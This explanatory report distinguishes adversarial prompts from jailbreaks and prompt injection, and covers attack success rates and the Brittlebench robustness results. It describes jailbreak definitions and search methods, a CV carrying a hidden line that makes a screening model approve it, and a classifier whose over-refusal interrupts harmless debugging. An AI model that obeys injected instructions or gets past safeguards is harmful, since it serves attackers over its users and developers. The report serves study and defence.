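# Adversarial prompts: how they expose weaknesses in language models, and how they differ from jailbreaks

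## What an adversarial prompt is

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes or selects to make a language model fail to meet a stated expectation. The expectation may be modest, such as giving the same answer when a question is reworded. The prompt doesn't have to contain a harmful request or come from someone with malicious intent. A teacher who misspells two words in a math problem to see whether a chatbot still gets it right is using an adversarial prompt, even if the chatbot answers correctly. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a product's protections against misuse (official documents word this differently), and some jailbreaks are also adversarial prompts.

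### From prompt to response

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as numbers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A neural network then uses these numbers to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

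The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how random it is. If token *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens *j*. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the program picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. At ordinary temperatures, one prompt therefore has many possible responses, some right and some wrong, and an unlucky early draw can start a faulty line of working that the rest of the response follows.

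Spelling affects the first step of processing, when a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but the tokenizer may split a misspelling of it into several. The network then receives a rather different sequence of numbers for a sentence that a person can easily read.

A commercial product adds layers around the network. Developers train the network further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its responses. This stage usually includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Developers also place a system prompt before the user's text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. Filters are separate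 programs that check the user's text or the response and can block either. All these measures count as safeguards when a developer adds them to prevent misuse. Typing into the finished product tests every layer at once, so if a harmless sum gets no answer, the cause may be a filter rather than the model's arithmetic.

### The adversarial example in images

The idea predates chatbots; Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on fooling spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a study of networks that label pictures. They expected that a change too small to see would not affect the label, since it cannot change what the picture shows. To test this, they took an image *x* that the network *f* labelled correctly, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* for which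 *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, keeping every pixel within its allowed range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, for every network and image tested, a search found a change that was hard to see and produced a wrong label. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". Testing with random noise alone would have made these networks look more robust than they were. On handwritten digits, changes found by search with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

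The changes that Szegedy and colleagues computed for one network also caused errors in others, though the error rate varied widely. Changes computed for one small digit-reading network caused 20.3% errors in another, while larger random noise caused none. For other pairs of networks, the rate was as low as 2%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε·m·n, where *m* is the average size of the weights. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each input adds only 0.00007, but together they add 7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move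 the total by about 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that real networks, though not linear, were close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their method computes the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. On photographs, an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change a label. On digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Researchers are still studying the phenomenon, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

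### What had to change for text

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can, for example by moving a pixel's value from 0.500 to 0.507. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, notes that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and that there is no gradient to follow because text is made of discrete units. One workaround is to use the lists of numbers with which the network represents words, since these have distances and gradients. But a small change to one word's numbers usually gives numbers that match no word, and the nearest real word may mean something else. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used nearest neighbours of this kind to change the meaning of a question deliberately, for example by replacing the broadcaster ABC with NBC.

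*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) states that in text, "all changes are perceptible". An image edit that nobody can see cannot alter the right answer, but a text edit can. Adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a model that changes its answer in response is right to do so. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) therefore says that edits should leave the "should-be" output unchanged, and notes that few of the studies it covered had considered this constraint.

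So for text, the requirement shifted from "too small to see" to "makes no difference to the correct answer". A meaning-preserving change, in this sense, is an edit that may be visible but leaves the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. Jia and Liang require that a human would still judge the stated answer to an altered test question correct, and that the altered version be "somehow" close to the original. No one has a formula for this closeness that covers every case.

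Researchers mostly rely on rules to limit how an attack may change a text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software toolkit that reimplements 16 published attacks. It combines a way of generating edits, such as swapping in synonyms or neighbouring letters, with limits such as a grammar check or a cap on how far a sentence's computed meaning may drift. In the paper's opening example, a program that judges the tone of reviews rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the program rates the line as negative with 100% confidence. "Spotless performance" is slightly odd English, but a reader would still understand it as praise.

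### The parts of an adversarial test

Every such test needs a reference behaviour, which is what the model ought to do on the input, because a failure is a departure from that behaviour. The tester must also decide which inputs or edits are allowed. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls the resulting set the search space. It contains every altered text that the permitted edits can produce and that satisfies the constraints. For a short sentence and a list of synonyms, it may contain a few hundred variants, and for a long prompt, it may contain far more than anyone could try.

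A tester can pick variants of a prompt at random, which estimates how the model does on a typical one, or search for the one on which it does worst. Szegedy and colleagues' results on digits show that the two methods can give very different results. Someone who searches real users' unedited questions for ones that make a model fail is also choosing adversarially, although the Institute's glossary limits an adversarial example to a *modified* sample.

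Last, a grader must decide whether each response counts as a failure. Morris and colleagues combine the grader and the reference behaviour in a single "goal function", which is reasonable for a program that outputs one label. But a chatbot outputs free text, so the grader itself becomes a source of error. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criterion the tester cares about from the judge that applies it, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another model. They warn that the judge is often highly imperfect. A criterion can also be precise but bad, as in their example of a test that counts a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

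Testers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader judges to have produced the failure they were looking for. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that is specific to a population of prompts, a system configuration (including the system prompt and temperature) and a definition of success.

A measured failure rate depends on what the tester counts as one attempt. If a prompt makes a model fail 20% of the time, a tester who asks once per prompt will report about 20%. One who asks ten times and counts a success if any response fails will report about 89%, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues compared both ways of counting on 100 harmful requests from a public test set. With a single attempt per request, the average success rate hardly changed with temperature except at the highest settings.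 But the success probabilities of individual requests spread out greatly as the temperature rose, which the average did not show. This spread matters when someone can try repeatedly, because a request that works only one time in five will probably work at least once in ten tries.

### A sum with two typing errors

A tester might start with the question "A box holds 12 pencils. Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left?" The reference behaviour is to answer 39. The tester allows edits to at most two words, each dropping one letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, and forbids changes to the digits, because turning 12 into 21 would change the right answer. Editing two randomly chosen words produces "Mia buys 4 boxs and gives awya 9 pencils" and leaves the rest unchanged. The grader accepts a response if its final number is 39, in figures or in words.

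The model answers 39 to the clean question and 48 to the misspelt one. The second answer is a failure because the misspelling did not change the correct answer. It shows only that the model got the question wrong on this occasion, with these settings, but one such case is enough to refute a claim that the model never makes this kind of error.

A tester who shows only this pair of answers has no evidence that the typing error caused the mistake, even though 48 is what remains if one skips the garbled "gives awya". If typing errors had no effect on this model and it got either version right 80% of the time, the chance of a right answer to the clean question followed by a wrong one to the misspelt question would be 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over ten questions of the same difficulty, the chance of at least one such pair would be about 83%, so the tester would probably find one to show.

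Counting only the worst of several results also lowers human scores. Jia and Liang tested whether the sentences they had added to reading passages would mislead people too. Human accuracy fell by 13.1 points when they scored people on the worst result among up to five altered versions of each passage, and by 3.4 points when they picked one altered version at random. They point out that much of the larger drop would have appeared even if five groups had read the same passage, because someone in one group or another makes a mistake.

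The remedy is to ask the model each version many times, in fresh conversations with identical settings. Suppose the model answers the clean question correctly 80 times out of 100. If it gets the misspelt one right 78 times, the two results are indistinguishable at this sample size. The attack success rate of 22% is then little evidence of a weakness to typing errors, because the model also fails the clean question 20% of the time. If it gets the misspelt version right only 50 times, the gap is 30 points with a standard error of about 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

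Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, and a reproducible switch from 39 to 48 shows that the edit changed the answer. But the misspelling itself may not have mattered, because the model may have been so close to a tie between the two answers that replacing "Mia" with "Nina" would also have caused the switch. To find out, the tester has to try correctly spelt rewordings alongside the misspelt ones. A claim about typing errors in general, rather than about "boxs" and "awya" in one question about pencils, requires testing many questions and many different errors.

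## How adversarial prompts differ from jailbreaks

The misspelt question about pencils would be an adversarial prompt even for a model with no safeguards, because the tester only needs a question with a correct answer that the model gets wrong. Nobody can jailbreak such a model, since it has no safeguards to get past. Official definitions agree on this difference but diverge on other points, and neither term has a settled meaning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a work on attacking and defending neural networks, notes that there is "no standardized definition of a valid jailbreak".

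### Official definitions of a jailbreak

Vassilev and colleagues, in their terminology for NIST, the US standards institute, define a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". A direct prompting attack comes from the system's main user, who only needs to be able to send the model text. Direct prompting attacks with other aims, such as extracting private information or manipulating the tools that the model operates, don't count as jailbreaks under this definition. The restrictions are technical measures by the system's owner, such as refusal training or a system prompt. The definition doesn't specify what the owner restricts, because the same techniques often get past restrictions on different kinds of misuse.

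The American non-profit MITRE defines *LLM Jailbreak*, entry AML.T0054 in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, more broadly. An attacker jailbreaks a model by getting it to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or guardrails, so that it produces output it is meant to withhold. The attacker can do this with prompts, but also by changing the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the network scores each token) or removing a safety mechanism. Anyone with the skill and hardware can make either change to a model whose developer has published the weights. Vassilev and colleagues treat retraining a model to stop refusing as a separate attack, "fine-tuning circumvention", which requires control of the model, not just the ability to prompt it.

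In a July 2026 post, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Like NIST's definition, this covers only prompts. Anthropic's safeguards include filters, which it calls classifiers, so a user who fools one has jailbroken the product even if the model's own training to refuse was never tested. The post also mentions "jailbreaks" (Anthropic's quotation marks) that make Claude reveal its system prompt, but does not treat them as a security risk, since Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

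If jailbreaks consist only of prompts, every jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, because refusal is one of the behaviours a tester can expect from a model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats jailbreak prompts this way, as adversarial inputs meant to overcome refusal. Under MITRE's definition, the two categories only partly overlap. A misspelt arithmetic question is an adversarial prompt but not a jailbreak, retraining a model's weights is a jailbreak that uses no prompt, and a request whose wording gets past a refusal is both.

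MITRE's wording is useful because it defines a jailbreak by what it defeats. From here on, this report uses "jailbreak" both for prompting a model into complying and for retraining it to comply, since either way the model produces what the developer meant to withhold. The drawback is that the term groups together attacks that need different defences. A filter on a company's servers can't stop someone from running an altered copy of the model at home, so anyone planning defences still needs NIST's division.

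### Three meanings of "adversarial"

In its broadest use, the word covers any input that someone makes in order to cause a failure. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes adversarial attacks on language models as inputs "intentionally crafted to induce unintended, incorrect, or unsafe behaviors", and factual errors are among its examples. (It also lists fine-tuning among the attackers' strategies, which stretches the word "input" rather far.)

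Other researchers reserve the word "adversarial" for the worst case. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) altered prompts with keyboard typos, lookalike or invisible characters, markup and layout changes, none of which changes the meaning for a human reader. They call these edits "non-adversarial" because they drew them at random. They study the average output of some part of the network over many random edits, whereas an adversary would look for the single edit that does the most damage. They drew 200 variants of each test example. A model that failed on one of the 200 would score 99.5% on average for that example and 0% in the worst case.

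The third use of "adversarial" ties it to harmful content. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking that the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts by ten full-time red teamers (people whose job is to make a system fail before others do). Almost all the prompts were "adversarial" in that their writers meant to elicit problematic responses, unlike prompts that "an innocent user may randomly stumble upon". Models with fewer seriously harmful responses ranked higher, so a model that refused every request would have ranked first, even if it failed on misspelt arithmetic. *SoK* (2025, short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, uses "adversarial prompt" similarly, for an input that elicits a harmful response.

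From here on, this report uses "adversarial prompt" in the broad sense, which includes even a random edit if the test is designed to provoke errors. This sense is the most useful for studying brittleness, the tendency of a model's success to change when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If "adversarial" meant only harmful, there would be no name for the misspelt question. If it meant only the worst case, the same text, such as "gives awya", would be adversarial when a search program found it but not when a random generator did. The broad sense does blur the distinction that Zhou and colleagues care about, so anyone reporting a failure rate has to say whether the tester sampled the prompts or searched for the worst ones.

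### What counts as success

A grader can check the answer to the pencils question by looking for the number 39. With a jailbreak, the model or product is always supposed to withhold something, and checking whether it did takes more than comparing two numbers.

*SoK* (2026), a separate survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker takes a harmful request, P_harm, that the model would normally refuse, and applies a transformation *T* to produce the jailbreak prompt, P_j = *T*(P_harm). The model gives a response *R* to P_j. The attack succeeds if Judge(*R*, P_harm) is true, meaning that the response fulfils the harmful intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request rather than with P_j, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. If the model mistakes the disguised request for a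 question about gardening and answers that, it has misinterpreted its input, but the jailbreak has failed.

This formula fits some cases badly, such as plain repetition. If a safeguard occasionally fails at random, a person who keeps sending the same request will probably get an answer eventually. That counts as a jailbreak under MITRE's definition because the person has obtained what the developer meant to withhold.

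Another case is harmless content that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. It calls a technique that gets such a request through a "minor" jailbreak. The safeguard has failed to work as designed, but there was no harmful intent for the judge in the formula to find. Anthropic and a laboratory that uses the formula could therefore count different numbers of jailbreaks for the same product and the same prompts.

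Every definition of a jailbreak still assumes there is a safeguard to get past. A model that hasn't yet been trained to refuse may write a fraudulent email for anyone who asks. That is a good reason not to release it, but the person asking hasn't got past anything. Scale AI's ranking could still have scored such a model, because the company wrote its own definitions of harm and applied them to every model. Scale AI noted that a companion app might properly allow sexual roleplay that would be out of place on another platform. A "violation" in such a ranking means that a model produced something the testers consider harmful. It is a jailbreak only if the model's developer had tried to prevent that output.

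### What the finding calls for

When a model fails on misspelt sums, its developer can train it on messier text or correct for the effect of the misspellings, and neither fix requires deciding which topics are dangerous. Zhou and colleagues correct for the effect. They argue that random edits often push a network's internal outputs in a consistent direction, so the simplest version of their method subtracts a constant *b*, replacing *M*(*x*) with *M*(*x*) − *b*.

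The measurement may also need fixing. If a model's exam score depends on how the questions are laid out, whoever publishes the score should test several layouts and report how much the scores vary.

Fixing a jailbreak means repairing a safeguard, which usually involves deciding what to block. After a report that a prompting technique had got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This over-refusal mostly affects users who never tried to jailbreak anything.

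### Instructions from someone else

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a language model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The program puts the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV into one prompt. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does, because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and the text it is assessing.

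Approving candidates is part of the program's ordinary work, so no safeguard forbids it. The model failed by following the candidate's instruction instead of the recruiter's. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the problem is whose instructions the model follows, not what it produces. Vassilev and colleagues point out that when a third party plants the instructions, the victim is often the system's own user.

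The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are used especially inconsistently. Willison (2024), a programmer who helped popularise "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reserve "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere. But OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of security risks for developers, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as does *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025).

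Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap partly because an ordinary chatbot also combines trusted text (the system prompt) with untrusted text (the user's message). Overriding the system prompt to get restricted content fits both of Willison's definitions, and Vassilev and colleagues call the method "direct prompt injection". The terms are easier to distinguish if "prompt injection" refers only to what they call the indirect kind, where instructions in material that the model reads make it obey someone other than its user or developer.

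Prompt injection also needs a different defence. David C thinks it may never be completely fixed, because the missing boundary is part of how language models work. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the attack. He recommends limiting what the system can do if an injection succeeds. He cites a rule that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A program that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

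### Intent, permission and release

People often use "jailbreak" as an accusation, which suggests that bad intent or lack of permission is part of its meaning. One way to test this is to change only the user's intent or permission, keeping the model, prompt and response the same, and see whether the developer would need to fix anything different.

The definition of a jailbreak should not depend on whether the person had permission. If a contracted tester gets a product to produce content it is supposed to refuse before release, and an outsider does the same with the same prompt after release, the same safeguard has failed and needs the same repair. If a jailbreak required a lack of permission, the developer could truthfully announce that nobody had jailbroken the product before release, even if its own testers had bypassed the safeguard many times.

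Permission can matter indirectly, though, because developers withhold different things from different people. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A member of the public jailbreaks Fable 5 by tricking it into giving help that Mythos 5 is meant to provide, but a partner who asks Mythos 5 for the same help isn't jailbreaking it. Permission affects what the safeguards are meant to withhold, so the definition of a jailbreak can stay the same.

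In its July post, Anthropic does treat authorisation as decisive, but for judging how the output is used. For risky security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, the company says that who is doing the work, and under what authorisation, separates legitimate from harmful cases. A professional with a client's written permission to attack its network may have an excellent reason to want the code, but would still be jailbreaking a public model by getting past its filter.

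Malice fails the same test, since a filter that lets through something it should block is equally faulty whether the sender is a criminal or a curious student. Malice does matter for how the company treats the sender. Vassilev and colleagues write that a company can respond to a successful attack by acting against users whose intentions appear malicious, for instance by banning them, or by fixing the vulnerability. Only the first response requires judging the user's intent.

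The purpose of finding a failure is harder to drop from the definition of an adversarial prompt, because failure rates on prompts chosen to cause trouble can't be read as failure rates in everyday use. Calling an accidental typo "adversarial" would hide that difference. A user who types "awya" by accident and gets a wrong answer has still run into the same weakness as a tester who typed it on purpose, and the repair is the same.

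Release determines how many people a failure can reach and may affect which laws or terms of service apply. A product's safeguards may also change at launch, so a report of a jailbreak should name the version. These differences don't justify using different names for the same act before and after release.

### Seven cases

| Case | Adversarial prompt? | Jailbreak? | What a failure calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
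| A misspelt exam question | Yes | No | Better training, or scores that cover several spellings |
| An irrelevant sentence in a sum | Yes | No | Better training, or tests with and without the sentence |
| A test that surfaces an invented citation | Yes, if the tester chose the question to provoke one | No | Better training, or a check against real publications |
| An authorised tester obtains refused content before release | Yes, if by prompting | Yes | A repaired safeguard before launch |
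| An outsider does the same to the live product | Yes, if by prompting | Yes | A repaired safeguard, and perhaps action on the account |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Yes | Only if they release something that a safeguard withholds | Limits on what the system can do; this is prompt injection |
| Weights retrained to remove refusals | No | Yes | Control over who can obtain or retrain the weights |

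A tester who gets a model to invent a citation in answer to an honest question has exposed an error but hasn't bypassed a safeguard, which in the sense used here prevents misuse. This case is the most likely to cause disagreement, because developers don't want their models to make up sources. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy and similar failures from the scope of their terminology when these occur outside adversarial use. A legal question that produces a false citation is an adversarial prompt if a tester chose it because models tend to invent cases on obscure points of law, but not if a lawyer asked it in the course of ordinary work.

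Whether the hidden text on the web page is a jailbreak depends on what it makes the assistant do. If it makes a shopping assistant recommend one brand of kettle, it need not bypass any safeguard against misuse. If it makes the assistant produce material that a filter should have stopped, it is also a jailbreak by MITRE's definition, but not by NIST's, which requires the main user to be the attacker.

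The official definitions disagree outright about retrained weights. Retraining is also hard for a developer to undo, because the developer can't recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

### The case for treating the terms as synonyms

People who write programs to search for these prompts have good reason to ignore the distinction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats jailbreaking as a search for a prompt *P* that maximizes the probability that *J*(*R*, *G*) = 1, where *R* is the model's response, *G* is a harmful goal, and *J* is a judge that returns 1 when *R* counts as a jailbreak for *G*. Much the same program can look for arithmetic failures if its writer replaces *J* with a rule that returns 1 whenever the final number isn't 39 and limits *P* to misspellings of the pencils question. Vassilev and colleagues note that some automated jailbreak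 searches follow from earlier methods for fooling programs that classify text.

The causes overlap too. One explanation of jailbreaks, which NIST calls "mismatched generalization", is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than the training that gave the model its abilities. The model may then competently answer an oddly worded request that it would have refused in plain wording. It may get a misspelled arithmetic problem wrong for a similar reason, because its training didn't cover such text well. Since refusal is also learned, one could describe every prompt-based jailbreak as a wrong answer to the question of whether to help.

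A prompt-based jailbreak is therefore one kind of adversarial prompt, but not all adversarial prompts are jailbreaks. Their causes can also differ. Vassilev and colleagues describe some jailbreaks as working through "competing objectives", where a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, whereas a typing error in a sum creates no such conflict.

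The remedies can work against each other. Training a model to cope with garbled text should help it with misspelt sums. But jailbreaks that exploit mismatched generalisation use requests that the model can handle and its safety training doesn't cover, so better handling of garbled text could give attackers more disguises unless the safety training expands as well. Similarly, a stricter filter may stop a jailbreak but lower the product's score on harmless tasks. The new Fable 5 classifier, for example, has interrupted users' debugging.

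The two kinds of failure also call for different measures of severity. For the misspelt question, the natural measure is the loss of accuracy, such as a fall from 80% to 50%. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's draft severity scale begins with capability gain, meaning how far a technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A technique that works every time but adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest rating. Anthropic has a stake in how people rate such findings, and it played down the one behind the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026 as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Measuring capability gain is still sound, because a government or a customer can't judge from a success rate alone how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. The measure doesn't apply to the pencils question, because nobody gains a capability from a model that answers 48.

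## Experiments that change the wording but not the task

Researchers measure how much wording matters in general by applying the same kinds of edit to thousands of exam questions and comparing a model's scores before and after. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout and moved the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Their prompts were "few-shot", meaning each showed the model a handful of solved examples before the question. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples, and after training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing models in a single format may favour some of them by accident.

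PromptRobust, a benchmark from the same year, combined changes of structure and style, as Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Brittlebench* (2026). They criticize most such studies for covering small models, and the few that tested leading commercial models for using a narrow set of edits or a single benchmark. *Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta and the Swiss university EPFL, uses 15 kinds of edit to test the common assumption that the problem would disappear as models got bigger.

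### Fifteen edits in four families

Six of the edits damage words or the spacing around them. They add typing errors, delete small words such as "of" and "to", merge words, split words, put spaces around punctuation, or insert runs of extra spaces throughout the text. Three edits pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three more add a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. The last three use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to paraphrase the question by changing its vocabulary, changing its grammar or rewording it freely.

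Some of these edits change a prompt much more than "boxs" and "awya" do. The default typing-error setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error but leaves equations unchanged. Word splitting and merging each have a 30% chance of affecting any given word.

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). Romanou and colleagues used these to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal, and six models whose weights are public, three from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They also tested two of those six on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

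To check that the edits preserved meaning, the researchers had GPT-5 compare 2,400 pairs of original and edited questions, covering the four edits most likely to change the meaning (typing errors, deleted small words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 found a change in meaning in only five pairs, so the paper reports that 99.8% were preserved. In those five, the edit had changed wording that the question's logic depended on, for example by breaking up "greater than".

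Three people labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of pairs. GPT-5 hardly ever reported a spoiled question, so most of the disagreements were presumably pairs where people saw damage and GPT-5 didn't. If so, the human estimate of the damage rate is closer to 6% than to 0.2%. That is still low for such rough edits, but word-level edits reduce accuracy by about the same amount, so some of the apparent brittleness may come from damaged questions.

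### Splitting the variance

Average accuracy can hide instability, because an edit that makes some right answers wrong and equally many wrong answers right leaves the average unchanged. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of GSM8K problems with the names swapped or the numbers reformatted, avoids this cancellation by counting "flips", cases where a model answers the original correctly but the variant incorrectly. This count misses changes from wrong to right.

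Romanou and colleagues count both. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given wording and 0 if it doesn't. With *D* for the question and *P* for the wording, the variance of *Y* over the whole grid of results splits exactly in two:

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

The first term, the item part, measures how much the questions differ in their average score over all wordings. It is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second term, the prompt part, measures how much the scores for a single question vary from wording to wording, averaged over the questions. The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total variance. For a model's overall score, the researchers add up the prompt parts from all the benchmarks and divide by the sum of the total variances.

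Suppose a model answers four questions under four wordings each:

| Question | Right (1) or wrong (0) under each wording | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 1 0 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 1 1 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The model gets 9 of the 16 answers right, a rate of 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.109. The remaining 0.137 is the item part, and the brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. Question C adds nothing to the prompt part because the model gets it wrong every time. A change from one wrong answer to another also adds nothing.

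The score was roughly 50% for most of the open models. It was lower for the two commercial models, though still above 25%, and their total variance was also smaller. The scores depend on the choice of edits, since a harsher set would raise every model's score, so they are useful for comparing models within *Brittlebench* but are not fixed properties of a model.

They are also upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version of each question only once and so can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs. A model that gets every question right 80% of the time at random, whatever the wording, has a total variance of 0.16. With four wordings and one try at each, the expected variance attributed to the prompt is 0.12, which gives a brittleness score of about 75% even though the wording has no effect. Romanou and colleagues derive a third term for this run-to-run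 variation but assume that it is close to zero. That is reasonable for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero. They say that remaining randomness is a particular concern for models they could reach only through a company's servers.

Guessing can also raise the score. More than half of the variance on GPQA and MMLU belonged to the prompt part. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have reached similar levels of knowledge but still differ in their sensitivity to wording. Another possible explanation for GPQA is that models are unstable mainly because they don't know the science. When a model doesn't know the answer to a hard question, a trivial edit may change its guess. If it guesses independently among four options for each wording, its accuracy on every question averages about 25%, so nearly all the variance falls in the prompt part.

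### How far the scores fell

The table gives drops in percentage points for prompts with no solved examples. Each family's figure is the drop from the worst edit in that family, averaged over the six benchmarks. *Brittlebench* then averages the four family figures. The last column is a plain average over all 15 edits, calculated from Romanou and colleagues' detailed results.

| Model | Word damage | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average of the four | Average of all 15 edits |
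|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

Qwen 3 8B looks more brittle than GPT-5 when judged by the worst edit in each family (6.6 points against 5.1), but less brittle by the plain average (2.4 against 4.1), because nearly all of its trouble with padding comes from quotation marks. Llama 3.1 8B loses 21.6 points to the same quotation marks, half of its clean score of 43.5%. The headline figure in the paper's abstract, a possible performance drop of about 21%, comes from this result and is far from typical.

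Damaging words is the only type of change that lowers every model's score, and scale helps only partly. Claude Opus 4.5 loses 6.5 points to scattered spaces and about 4.3 to typing errors, while the much smaller Qwen 3 4B loses 9.3 to typing errors. Paraphrasing has little effect except on GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues wonder whether this is because GPT-4o's paraphrases standardise the language and so make the questions easier to process. If so, the result would not show how models cope with the ways people rephrase things.

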